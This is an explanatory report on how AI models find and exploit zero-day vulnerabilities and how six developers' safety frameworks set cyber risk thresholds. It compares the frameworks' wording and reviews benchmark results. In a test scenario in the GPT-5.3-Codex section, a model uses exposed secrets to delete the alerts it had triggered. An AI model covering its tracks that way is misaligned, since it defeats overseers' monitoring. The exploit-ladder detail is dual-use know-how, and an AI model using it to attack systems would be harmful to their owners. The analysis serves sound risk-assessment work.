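# Finding unknown software vulnerabilities: how AI developers' cyber risk thresholds and system cards treat it

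## What is a zero-day, and what separates finding one from using it?

A zero-day is a vulnerability in software or hardware that the maker does not know about when someone finds it, so no fix exists. Spies, surveillance companies and criminals use zero-days to break into systems even when they are fully up to date. Security researchers look for them so that makers can fix them first. AI models now find them too. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model, made by the AI company Anthropic, had found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and every major web browser.

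Several AI developers publish policies that tie stronger protections to a model's ability to find unknown software vulnerabilities. To understand those policies, readers need some computer security vocabulary and a sense of how much more work it takes to break into a system using a flaw than to notice the flaw.

### Vulnerabilities, zero-days and N-days

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what a system's security rules forbid. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) is a US organisation that helps researchers and software makers handle newly found flaws. Its *Vulnerability* defines the term a little more widely, as any set of conditions or behaviours that allows a violation of a security policy, even an unwritten one. Those conditions can come from a programming mistake, a careless setting, or two systems that work correctly on their own but interact badly. The harm can range from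 a stranger reading private data to physical injury.

A vulnerability is a weakness in software, and an exploit is the working code or series of steps that uses it to gain unauthorised access or control. Many vulnerabilities never get an exploit.

An N-day is a vulnerability that is already public, usually with a fix available. Carlini and colleagues attribute a large share of real-world harm to N-days, because many owners are slow to install fixes and because the fix itself shows an attacker where the flaw was. Some cases are hard to classify as either an N-day or a zero-day. The security testing company Irregular describes one in *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, its evaluation of an OpenAI model. Programmers had added a fix to a project's public source code 55 minutes before the test began. The model found the fix, worked on the assumption that the installed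 version still had the flaw, and had a working exploit about five hours after the fix appeared. Users received the fix four days later.

People in the field disagree on what "zero-day" means. CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* lists three meanings for "zero-day vulnerability" alone: neither the maker nor the public knows of it, the public learns of it before the maker does, or the public learns of it before a fix exists. Google's threat researchers use a narrower definition. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) count a flaw only if attackers used it before a fix was public, and they found 90 such cases in 2025. Anthropic's announcement of thousands of serious flaws counts discoveries, whether or not anyone used them in an attack, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

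### From a crash to an exploit chain

In an invented example, a phone comes with an app that displays pictures, including ones from strangers. The operating system runs the app in a sandbox, which isolates it from the rest of the phone. A tester asks an AI model to attack the app.

The model feeds the app damaged picture files until one makes it crash. The tester can conclude very little from such a crash, because the app may have run out of memory or one of its own safety checks may have stopped it. The open-ended vulnerability research test described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) counts crashes only as leads.

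The model then trims the file and shows that the same small piece crashes a fresh copy of the app every time, which makes the bug reproducible. The tester now knows that the app contains a real mistake that a programmer could find and fix, but not yet whether the mistake matters for security. With an N-day, testers can confirm that the model has hit the right bug by comparing what the file does on the flawed version and the repaired one. A zero-day has no repaired version, so testers rely on tools that detect forbidden memory access and on people who read the reports.

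Suppose the tool shows that the app writes part of the picture outside the memory it had set aside for it, and that any stranger can cause this by sending a file. Now the tester can say which rule the bug breaks and who could break it, so it is a security-relevant flaw. If the maker has never heard of it, the model has found a zero-day. A headline that an AI "found a zero-day" need mean no more than this. (Sometimes the crash is itself the harm. A 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, would let an attacker crash machines over a network, which is serious for anyone who runs a service on them.)

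With more work, the model finds a way to control what the app writes and where, or to read memory it should not see. Security researchers call each of these forms of partial control a primitive. The tester can now conclude that the flaw is probably usable, though an attacker still cannot make the app carry out a specific action of their choice.

The model has a working exploit when the picture makes the app carry out the sender's instructions. This shows that the model can use the flaw in this version of the app, with whatever defences the tester left on. But the sender is still inside the sandbox. To reach the rest of the phone, the model needs another flaw, perhaps in the operating system, and possibly a third to find where things are in memory. An exploit chain combines several exploits to defeat successive layers of defence. If the chain works on an up-to-date phone with its normal settings,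 the tester can conclude that the model defeated a defended system, and can check the test record to see how much human help it had.

Attackers chain vulnerabilities to get past modern defences. For example, operating systems place their code and data at unpredictable positions, so an attacker who can write to memory does not know what they are overwriting. Carlini and colleagues describe Mythos Preview getting past this defence in Linux by pairing a flaw that reveals memory with another that alters it. In nearly a dozen cases, it linked between two and four flaws into a working exploit. Human attackers also chain flaws, and Charrier and colleagues note that several of the chains discovered in 2025 used three or more vulnerabilities.

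A hardened target is a system with strong defences of this kind switched on. The term has no exact boundary, but the usual examples are current browsers and kernels (the core of an operating system). *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such defences help. Models were given 898 real flaws, each with an input that already triggered it, and asked for a working exploit. Within two hours, with standard defences off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120. Switching the defences on cut the success rates substantially, but not to zero.

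*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests how far up this ladder models can get. It uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages, with its normal defences left on. The models received a description of each flaw and the fix for it, so the test measures exploitation, not discovery. Lee and Brumley checked for 16 capabilities, which they group into five tiers. For three of the models, the table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which the model reached each stage.

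| Stage reached | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the flawed code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggered the bug | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| Partial control inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| Partial control beyond the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Redirected the program | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Ran code of its own choosing | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Opus 4.7 would have scored about two-thirds of Mythos Preview's level on a test that stopped at the crash, but zero on a test of full control. Lee and Brumley tested nine models. Four, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, generally got stuck at the sandbox, and four others seldom got further than triggering the bug. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026), a later study using the same ladder, separately reports the share of runs that get past the sandbox. These scores date from May 2026 and no longer mark the limit of what AI can do. In September,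 Mathrubhumi (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench.

Lee and Brumley number their tiers downwards, so tier 1 is full control. This is easy to confuse with Anthropic's own five-tier ladder, where tier 1 is a basic crash.

### Severity ratings

Most published vulnerabilities carry a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS. In its current version, a score of 0.1 to 3.9 is low, 4.0 to 6.9 is medium, 7.0 to 8.9 is high, and 9.0 to 10 is critical. *Prioritizing patching*, a guide from the security company Sophos, lists the factors that determine the score. Some concern how easy the attack is, such as whether the attacker can work over a network, needs an account, or needs the victim to click on something. The rest concern how much the attack would damage the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data and systems.

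The score therefore includes ease of attack, but scorers judge this from the flaw's properties, so a flaw can rate as critical before anyone has written an exploit for it. *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US government's National Vulnerability Database, states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". The database's staff also assume the worst about anything a software maker leaves out, so a flaw that the maker announces with no details scores 10.0.

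A severe flaw can be very hard to use. Mythos Preview found ways to corrupt the Linux kernel's memory, many of which an attacker could trigger from another machine. After several thousand scans, it had not managed to exploit any of those remotely because Linux's other defences blocked it. It also found a flaw in a program that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart, but could not build a working exploit. A flaw can also be easier to exploit than it looks. Carlini and colleagues say that from reading the code they might have dismissed one flaw in the FreeBSD operating system as unexploitable, since a standard defence should have blocked it. The model's exploit worked because that defence did not cover the affected code.

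These ratings and OpenAI's safety policy both use the words "High" and "Critical", which causes confusion. A critical vulnerability is a flaw with a CVSS score of 9 or more, while OpenAI's Critical level refers to a certain degree of hacking ability in a model. A model can find a critical vulnerability while being far below that level.

### Coordinated disclosure

Details of a zero-day are as useful to an attacker as to the people who have to fix it. Researchers therefore practise coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the maker privately and withhold the details until a fix is out. CERT/CC's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* summarizes the process as repeatedly asking what to do with the information and who else to tell, until there is nothing more to do and no one else to tell.

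This makes it hard for AI developers to prove what their models have found. In April 2026, Anthropic had people check the most serious reports before sending them out, and promised to publish the details within 135 days of telling the software's maker. At that point, makers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found, so outsiders could examine almost none of them. In the meantime, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of files, for some of its reports and exploits. Once Anthropic releases a file, anyone can use its hash to confirm that the file existed in April in exactly that form, but until then outsiders can't tell from the hash whether the contents are correct or important.

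### How a test result is meant to lead to a safeguard

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. Safeguards are measures that reduce the chance of harm, such as having the model refuse certain requests, monitoring use, restricting access, or protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. The developer publishes a system card with each major model, which reports on the model's capabilities, risks and safeguards.

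OpenAI's framework has two cyber thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5, from April 2026, as High, and tested whether it reached Critical by having it work on widely used, hardened software. The model produced no functional exploit of critical severity against that software in its standard configuration, and OpenAI placed it below Critical. The company still expanded its safeguards against misuse and pointed security professionals to a trusted access programme, which gives vetted users versions with fewer restrictions.

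OpenAI's *Safety overview* says that GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, met the Critical threshold in September, and that the company therefore strengthened its protections in the product and around its own internal use of the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* adds that only a group of testers would get the most advanced cyber abilities at first.

Anyone who writes a cyber risk threshold has to choose which stage of capability triggers it, from finding a vulnerability to exploiting it, even if the wording never mentions stages. A model would reach a threshold set at finding real vulnerabilities much earlier than one set at building whole exploit chains against hardened targets without human help.

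### Why testers turned to unknown flaws

Until recently, developers measured models' hacking ability mainly with problems that had known answers. Some were capture-the-flag challenges, where the model breaks into a purpose-built program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. In others, the model had to trigger a known flaw in real software. Such tests are easy to grade, and every model faces the same task.

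By 2026 the best models were solving nearly all of these challenges. Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges in a set called Cybench on every attempt, according to the newsletter writer kenhuangus, who quotes Anthropic's view that the set is no longer informative enough about leading models. OpenAI did not run its professional-level challenges on GPT-5.5 Pro, a more powerful setting of GPT-5.5, because the ordinary setting had already saturated them. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved all 22 of Irregular's medium and hard single-skill challenges at least once.

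High scores were also hard to interpret. Models learn from large amounts of public code and security writing, so a good result may reflect memory of the answer, as *OpenAnt* (2026) warns. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) advises treating results on public tests as an upper bound on ability. Tests on known flaws can also understate ability. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) points out that many give credit only for one chosen flaw, so a model that finds a different but equally real one may score nothing.

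Carlini and colleagues turned to zero-days for these reasons, arguing that a model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody had yet described. That is true of the flaw itself, but a similar bug elsewhere or a recent fix in public code can still help a model find it, as happened in Irregular's 55-minute case. The search is also useful because the software's makers can fix the flaws it finds.

Testers have no complete list of the flaws in real software, so when a model reports nothing, they cannot tell whether it missed a flaw or there was none to find. Irregular's newest test, FrontierCyber, partly addresses this by setting the goal in advance. The model gets an ordinary current product with its production defences on and no planted flaws, and Irregular checks whether it reached a stated objective, by whatever route. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges. In those 19, it broke into products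 in common use, but any of the other 178 may have been too hard for the model or impossible for anyone.

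## How do developers' frameworks word their cyber thresholds?

To decide whether a result such as 19 challenges solved out of 197 puts a model above a capability threshold, a developer has to compare the result with the wording of its own safety framework. The wordings differ so much that the same model could cross one company's threshold and fall well short of another's.

### Six developers' texts side by side

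The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, collected the cyber thresholds of six member developers as of January 2026 in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). The table does not include xAI, although METR, a group that evaluates AI models, counts xAI among twelve developers with published frameworks in its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

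Three of the six developers have issued new versions since January. The table below uses version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), from 17 April, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from 8 July. The OpenAI rows use version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), from 15 April. The Meta row uses the 2025 wording, which Meta replaced in April 2026. The Microsoft and Amazon rows use the January 2026 texts.

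| Threshold | Does it name unknown vulnerabilities? | Must the model help exploit them? | Against what targets? | How much human help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | No, only "operationally relevant" ones | Yes, on one of two routes | "Reasonably hardened" ones, on the other route | Little: the work is automated |
| OpenAI, Critical | Yes, on one of two routes | Yes | Many hardened, real-world critical systems | None, beyond a goal |
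| Anthropic | No cyber threshold | – | – | – |
| Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift level 1 | No | No | Not stated | Not stated |
| Meta, Cyber 2 (2025, since replaced) | Yes | Yes, reliably | Popular, current, well-secured software | Little: the work is automated |
| Microsoft, High | As an example | In the example | Critical infrastructure, among others | A person of low to medium skill uses the model |
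| Microsoft, Critical | No, only "major" ones | Yes, on one of two routes | Hardened ones, on the other route | A novice or an expert uses the model |
| Amazon | Yes, "new, high-value" ones | Yes | Not stated | A moderately skilled person uses the model |

The Frontier Model Forum concludes that nearly every company treats the discovery of zero-day exploits as a major marker. That was a fair summary in January, when all of the six frameworks except Google DeepMind's mentioned something similar. But Anthropic's and Microsoft's frameworks gave it as one example of a broader ability to carry out destructive attacks, so a model could have met either threshold without finding an unknown vulnerability. Anthropic's policy no longer includes that passage.

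The Forum also uses "vulnerability discovery" and "discovery of zero-day exploits" interchangeably, though the two are far apart on the ladder from crash to exploit chain. The companies word their own texts more carefully, and wherever one of these texts mentions unknown vulnerabilities, it also requires exploits. None of the six developers sets a threshold at discovery alone, so a model could find many serious zero-days without crossing any of these thresholds, provided it could not turn them into working attacks.

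### OpenAI's High level

OpenAI's framework rates a model High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". A bottleneck is whatever limits the number of attacks today, such as a shortage of skilled attackers. Under the framework, a model could remove one by automating either whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities".

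The framework does not define "operationally relevant". The phrase most naturally means a vulnerability that an attacker could use in a real operation, and many N-days fit that description as well as zero-days do. The harm OpenAI describes at this level, a larger volume of existing kinds of attack, supports this reading. A model could therefore reach the High threshold without finding any previously unknown vulnerabilities.

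In December 2025, OpenAI described its High level differently. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) describes a High model as one that can either build "working zero-day remote exploits" for well-defended systems or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. OpenAI said it would plan as though each new model might reach that level. A remote exploit works over a network, so the attacker doesn't need prior access to the machine.

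The change could affect how a model is classified. Suppose a model never finds a new vulnerability but can, without human guidance, break into thousands of organisations that were slow to install fixes. It looks High under the framework because it removes a bottleneck by automating the exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. It probably falls short under the December description because it builds no zero-day exploits and its break-ins are neither complex nor stealthy.

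Suppose an expert steers a model for several weeks and produces a single remote exploit for a fully updated phone. This satisfies the December description but does not seem to satisfy the framework, because if each exploit still takes weeks of an expert's time, the shortage of experts limits attackers as much as before.

A model that coaches a team of human intruders on staying hidden inside a factory's network also fits the December description, which requires only meaningful help, but both of the framework's routes require automation. OpenAI could still decide that a model had removed a bottleneck in some third way, because the framework introduces its routes with the word "including".

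OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document that explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union, contains another version. Its Tier 2 repeats most of the High wording but adds that the model gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". "Uplift" means how much better people do with a model's help than without it. The examples beside Tier 2 include technical novelty in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, which brings the tier closer to the December post.

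The *Preparedness Framework* is the policy and the blog post only explains it, so the policy's wording should count for more. But the post is the clearest statement of what OpenAI had in mind when it began preparing for High models, and it puts the High threshold much closer to Critical than the policy does. A High rating alone doesn't show whether a model has ever found a zero-day.

### OpenAI's Critical level, phrase by phrase

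A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is the one about unknown vulnerabilities. It requires that the model, with the help of tools, be able to "identify and develop" zero-day exploits that are "functional" and cover "all severity levels". The model must manage this in "many hardened real-world critical systems", and it must do so "without human intervention".

"Identify and develop" means the model must both find the vulnerability and build the exploit, so a test of exploitation alone, like ExploitBench, covers only the second step. A crash does not count as a "functional" exploit. Whether partial control counts, such as reading memory that should be off limits, depends on what the exploit is supposed to do, which the framework does not specify.

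OpenAI's framework does not specify a severity scale for the phrase "all severity levels." If OpenAI means the usual CVSS ratings, the phrase covers everything from low to critical. The sensible reading is that a model must be able to produce exploits up to the top of the scale. A literal reading would exclude a model that produced only the most severe exploits, which cannot be the intention. OpenAI seems to read it this way too, since its stated reason for keeping GPT-5.5 below the threshold was the lack of a critical-severity exploit.

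**"Many"** is the only word in the condition that refers to a quantity. The condition gives no number and doesn't make clear what to count. "Many" applies to systems, so twenty exploits for one browser would seem to count once. But a flaw in shared code can expose hundreds of products, and a company could reasonably count those as one system or hundreds.

OpenAI does not define **"hardened"**. It uses "reasonably hardened" at the High level and "hardened" alone at Critical, which presumably means stronger defences, but the framework does not list which defences must be switched on. The Frontier Model Forum finds limited agreement across the industry on what counts as best practice in security, and suggests that developers may need to settle what "state of the art" means.

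The phrase "critical systems" could mean systems that society depends on, such as power grids and hospitals, or software that nearly everyone uses, such as browsers and operating systems. OpenAI's explanation of the risk mentions military and industrial systems and OpenAI's own infrastructure. Testers can install a browser on a spare computer but cannot freely attack a working power station, so most of the evidence will concern widely used software. That evidence has some bearing on power stations, because industrial sites also run ordinary operating systems, but it does not test the stations themselves.

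**"Without human intervention"** is an absolute standard, so it needs no number, but it does need a defined point from which human involvement counts as intervention. Someone always sets up the computer, supplies the tools and starts the run. That person might also pick the target, point to a promising part of the code, restart a stalled attempt or discard false reports, and it is unclear how much of this counts. The second condition for Critical allows a human to supply a goal, which the first does not mention.

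A model meets the second condition if, given only "a high level desired goal", it can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking hardened targets from start to finish. This condition does not require zero-days, so a model could reach Critical by attacking such targets with stolen passwords and N-days combined in a way no one had tried.

People have to decide what the text leaves open. OpenAI runs automated tests with pass marks chosen in advance, which it calls indicative thresholds. A group of its leaders then makes what the framework calls a "holistic judgment" from all the evidence. The framework does not include the pass marks for cyber. The Forum describes a similar practice across the industry and acknowledges that nobody yet knows which combination of evidence should determine whether a model has reached a threshold.

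OpenAI has also changed the burden of proof in practice. According to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. It took this position on Astra in August 2026. Because this precautionary rule covers what a model might be able to do, a model will usually meet it before it is capable enough to meet the threshold as worded.

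### From the 2023 framework to version 2

OpenAI first published the framework in December 2023, with four levels. Version 2 dropped the lower two, "low" and "medium", because they had played no part in the company's work. It also tied the remaining levels, High and Critical, to kinds of risk. A High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, while a Critical capability opens a new route "with no ready precedent".

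This definition helps interpret the word "many". Human attackers already find and use zero-days, so a model that produced one more would add to an existing danger, which is how OpenAI describes High. OpenAI says attacks based on new zero-days concern it because they are "unpredictable and scarce". It would be unprecedented for that scarcity to end, so that one person could have working exploits for most of the software they wanted to attack. On this reading, a handful of exploits would not count as "many". In describing the risk, OpenAI refers to exploits for "all software", which is a higher bar than the threshold sets.

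In version 2, OpenAI also said it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) restated version 2's Critical wording essentially unchanged and applied it to Astra, so the company had to make its first serious decision about the Critical level using wording it had meant to revise. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised a broader approach that would extend the framework.

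### Meta's race against defenders

Meta's 2025 framework referred to unknown vulnerabilities more directly than the other five. Its Cyber 2 outcome was the automated discovery and "reliable exploitation of critical zero-day vulnerabilities" in popular, up-to-date software that follows good security practice. The model also had to do this before defenders could find and fix the vulnerabilities.

It differed from OpenAI's Critical level in three ways. It required only vulnerabilities of critical severity. It also required reliability, so an exploit that worked one time in fifty might not have counted. Finally, the result depended on how quickly other people acted. The same model with the same exploits would cross the threshold if software makers took months to issue fixes, but could stay below it if they had an equally good model and used it first. That is a sensible way to think about danger,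 but nobody could apply the test by looking at the model alone.

A second outcome, Cyber 1, was the automated takeover of a company-sized network protected by best practice, such as full patching and multi-factor login. Its definition did not mention zero-days, but most N-days no longer work in a fully patched network, so an attacker has to rely on unknown vulnerabilities, careless settings or deceived employees. The third, Cyber 3, concerned large-scale fraud and scams and required no software vulnerability.

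In April 2026, Meta replaced this document with version 2, renamed the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The new version keeps cybersecurity as one of three areas of catastrophic risk, alongside chemical and biological weapons and loss of control. Meta says it is more rigorous, builds on the original, covers a wider range of risks, and changes how the company decides on releases. The three outcomes of 2025 are therefore best read as Meta's former criteria.

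### Thresholds that measure help to attackers

Amazon's and Microsoft's thresholds refer to the person using the model. Amazon's specifies a "moderately skilled actor", roughly someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking. A model reaches the threshold if it gives that person enough help to discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. The threshold therefore depends on both the technical result and the uplift the model provides. If an elite team used a model to find a zero-day in a browser, that would be weak evidence that the model had reached Amazon's threshold, because the team might have found it anyway.

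Testing such a threshold properly requires human participants. In the controlled trials that the Frontier Model Forum describes, one group attempts a task with the model, another attempts it with ordinary resources such as a search engine, and researchers compare the results. These trials take far longer than running a model alone overnight, and they don't establish how big a difference matters. The frameworks use words such as "significant", "meaningful" and "material", and the Forum acknowledges that developers have to rely on their own judgement about what these mean.

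Microsoft's framework has four levels. A model reaches the High level if it meaningfully helps someone of low to medium skill carry out highly disruptive attacks, and the framework gives the discovery of new zero-day exploit chains as one example. A model reaches Critical, the level above, if it helps a low-skilled person identify and exploit "major vulnerabilities", or if it enables a well-resourced expert to use novel and effective strategies against hardened targets. The Critical definition does not mention zero-days. Microsoft's example for High is therefore an ability that OpenAI places at the top of its scale, so the two companies' "High" and "Critical" labels cannot be compared.

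Microsoft's reference to experts is unusual. Most frameworks concentrate on novices, on the theory that AI matters most where it supplies missing skill. The Forum points out that this leaves out the groups already capable of the worst attacks, such as government hacking teams. Those teams may gain less from a model, but a small gain for them could matter more. The omission seems particularly serious for zero-days, since finding them has long been specialists' work, and a specialist would gain a great deal from being able to search fifty programs in the time it used to take to search one.

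### Google DeepMind's threshold of expected harm

Google DeepMind has one cyber threshold, which it calls a Critical Capability Level. A model reaches it by giving enough help with high-impact cyber attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". A footnote defines the baseline as a world without generative AI. The threshold does not specify a feat or a type of attacker. The wording was the same in January 2026.

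Expected harm is an average over what might happen. For each kind of attack, one multiplies the number of successful attacks by the typical damage, and the threshold concerns how much the total grows because of the model:

*additional expected harm = sum over kinds of attack of (successes with the model − successes without generative AI) × damage per success*

In an invented example, a model raises the number of successful attacks on hospitals from 20 to 70 a year, and each attack costs 20 million dollars. The additional expected harm is 50 × 20 million, or one billion dollars a year. The attackers might have used only known vulnerabilities (N-days). But a model could also produce exploits for every major browser and add little harm, if the browsers' makers used the model first and fixed the vulnerabilities it found.

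Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Level does not put a number on "severe", and nobody can observe how many attacks would have happened without generative AI. The company therefore also sets lower "alert thresholds", which it can test with early warning evaluations and which a model should reach before the Critical Capability Level. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company examines how close the model is to the Critical Capability Level. If it is "still far away" and the risk remains acceptable, the response may include moving the alert threshold. A zero-day finding could thus be part of the evidence without having a fixed weight in the decision.

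Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision added Tracked Capability Levels, a class of lower thresholds meant to catch risks that are significant but less than severe. According to a note added that month to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), these apply only in certain domains. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and another covers models that might evade human control. There is none for cyber, so the written framework has a single cyber threshold, set at severe harm, with only the alerts below it.

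### Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold

Anthropic's current policy lists four thresholds, none of which covers cyber attacks. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one covers AI systems that might sabotage the organisations relying on them, and one covers the automation of research.

The policy also had no cyber threshold when Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, so such a threshold was not the reason Anthropic restricted the model. Anthropic (2026) dates version 3.0, a complete rewrite, to 24 February, version 3.1 to 2 April and version 3.2 to 29 April. The policy commits the company to recording every difference between versions, and the entries from 3.1 to 3.4 do not mention a cyber threshold being added or removed.

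It is less clear whether Anthropic's policy had a formal cyber threshold before the rewrite. The Frontier Model Forum's table lists one called "Cyber Operations", taken from the version then in force. It described an ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", and its first example was the discovery of new zero-day exploit chains. But the policy's change log lists new thresholds for AI research in 2024 and for weapons in 2025, and none for cyber. That suggests the cyber passage had a lower standing than the others, although a change log is weak evidence of what the policy already contained.

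Anthropic assesses cyber offence under a separate *Frontier Compliance Framework*, its response to California's requirement that large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks. It reserves the *Responsible Scaling Policy* for the most extreme outcomes, such as threats to human existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and leaves legal definitions of catastrophe to the compliance documents. OpenAI, which also sets a high bar, has concluded that cyber attacks could reach that scale, though one could argue that they seldom do. The Forum describes advanced cyber threats as a key risk in every member's framework.

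### Feats against harm

Thresholds defined by a specific feat have a major advantage: a developer's claim that its model falls below one can be proven wrong. For example, if a developer says its model cannot build a working exploit for a current browser, someone can disprove this by using the model to build one. A single exploit cannot disprove a claim that expected harm is low, because the software's maker may fix the flaw quickly or attackers may have easier methods.

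Thresholds based on feats, such as finding a zero-day, can miss harm. Criminals profit from N-days and stolen passwords, so a framework that covered only zero-days would overlook a model that made ordinary cybercrime ten times cheaper. OpenAI's High level avoids this problem by taking scale into account. Thresholds based on feats also go out of date. The Frontier Model Forum observes that an advanced capability today may become routine defensive practice later. Once every software maker scans its code with a strong model, finding a zero-day may become harder, or may matter less because the fix arrives within hours. Developers would then have to rewrite a threshold based on feats, while one based on harm would still apply without changes.

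The baseline matters just as much but gets less attention. Google DeepMind compares its model with a world without generative AI, so the release of a rival's model doesn't raise the threshold. Amazon's threshold requires a model to provide help "beyond other publicly available research or tools". If "tools" includes other companies' AI models, every strong public release makes Amazon's threshold harder to reach, and a model that easily finds zero-days could stay below it because competing models easily find them too.

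Companies choose capabilities as stand-ins for harm, but OpenAI's documents give reason to doubt how well the two match. The *Preparedness Framework* concerns severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks starting at more than 50 deaths or one billion dollars in damage from a single incident. Its financial threshold is hundreds of times lower, yet its highest cyber tier uses the same description of zero-day exploits in many hardened systems as the *Preparedness Framework*'s Critical level.

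## Why did OpenAI models that found zero-days stay below its highest level?

From February to early August 2026, OpenAI released several models that it treated as High for cyber risk and none that it treated as Critical. At least two of them, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, found and exploited zero-days in widely used products. OpenAI kept them below Critical because neither model completed a harder task in the company's tests, which was to build a complete exploit chain against software such as a current browser. How well those results support the decision depends on the quality of the tests and on how one interprets a few words of OpenAI's framework.

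### GPT-5.3-Codex: High as a precaution

GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released on 5 February 2026, was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. According to Fast Company Middle East, it was also the first that the company had directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that it was the first model that "hits 'high'", as Fortune (2026) reported. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold, though it could not rule this out.

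OpenAI studied past attacks that had caused severe harm and concluded that each had required the same three skills: finding advanced exploits that work in practice, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. It chose a test for each skill and set a pass mark, which it calls a canary threshold. By this reasoning, a model that fails any of the tests lacks something a High model needs, but passing them all doesn't prove that a model is High, because it may just be good at the tests.

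For the first skill, OpenAI used professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, on which GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. For the second, it used Cyber Range, a set of 15 simulated networks that the model must break into in several steps. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of them and GPT-5.2-Codex completed 8. In one, GPT-5.3-Codex exploited a flaw in a network service. The flaw had been public since 2025, but the model had no internet access to look it up and rediscovered it just by probing the service.

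OpenAI tested consistency with CVE-Bench, in which models attack web applications with known flaws. It ran 34 challenges three times each, and GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 90% of attempts, against 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI said GPT-5.2-Codex had missed High because it was not consistent enough. If it fell short on CVE-Bench, a difference of about three attempts out of 102 put the two models on opposite sides of the pass mark. That is a fair reason for caution, but weak evidence that the new model could do something the old one could not.

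None of these tests required a zero-day. OpenAI ran CVE-Bench in what it calls the "zero-day" configuration, but this only means that the model received no description of the flaw. The nearest thing to an unknown vulnerability was a mistake OpenAI had made in building its own test, not a flaw in a product. The model noticed that a logging service was exposing secrets, and used them in one scenario to delete the alerts it had set off and in another to recover a password.

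Irregular's results also gave reason for doubt. In its tests, a near-final version of the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios in CyScenarioBench. The model scored 72% on Irregular's single-skill challenges in vulnerability research and exploitation, compared with 75% for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI conceded that, unlike a hardened target, its simulated networks had no defenders who might notice and interrupt an attack. The first High rating was therefore a precaution and had little to do with whether the model could find unknown flaws.

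### VulnLMP, the test for Critical

OpenAI could not use tests of this kind to decide whether a model reached Critical, because the first of that level's two conditions requires zero-day exploits in hardened systems. For GPT-5.5, released on 23 April, it used VulnLMP, its most open-ended internal cyber test. The targets are real, widely used, hardened programs, including browsers, and the model can read their source code. A harness, the software that runs the model and gives it tools, runs many lines of investigation in parallel for days, with a lot of computing power available. The model has to choose which part of a program to attack, build tools for that target, discard misleading crashes, reproduce the promising ones and try to turn a bug into partial control.

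A model that searches for days will produce many reports, many of them wrong. OpenAI counts crashes only as leads. For stronger credit, the model needs a reproducible result, comparison runs that rule out other explanations, and proof that the flaw does harm or gives an attacker some control. That proof has to come through a channel that the checking system controls, so the model can't get credit just by describing a success convincingly.

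GPT-5.5 sustained research campaigns for several days, produced inputs that triggered real bugs, and explained what caused them. In its best runs, it found credible memory flaws in hardened targets and could use some of them to read memory, alter it or divert the program from its normal path in a controlled way. In the progression from a crash to an exploit chain, this level of control comes just before a working exploit. The model never produced a full chain, or any other result that the checkers confirmed as Critical.

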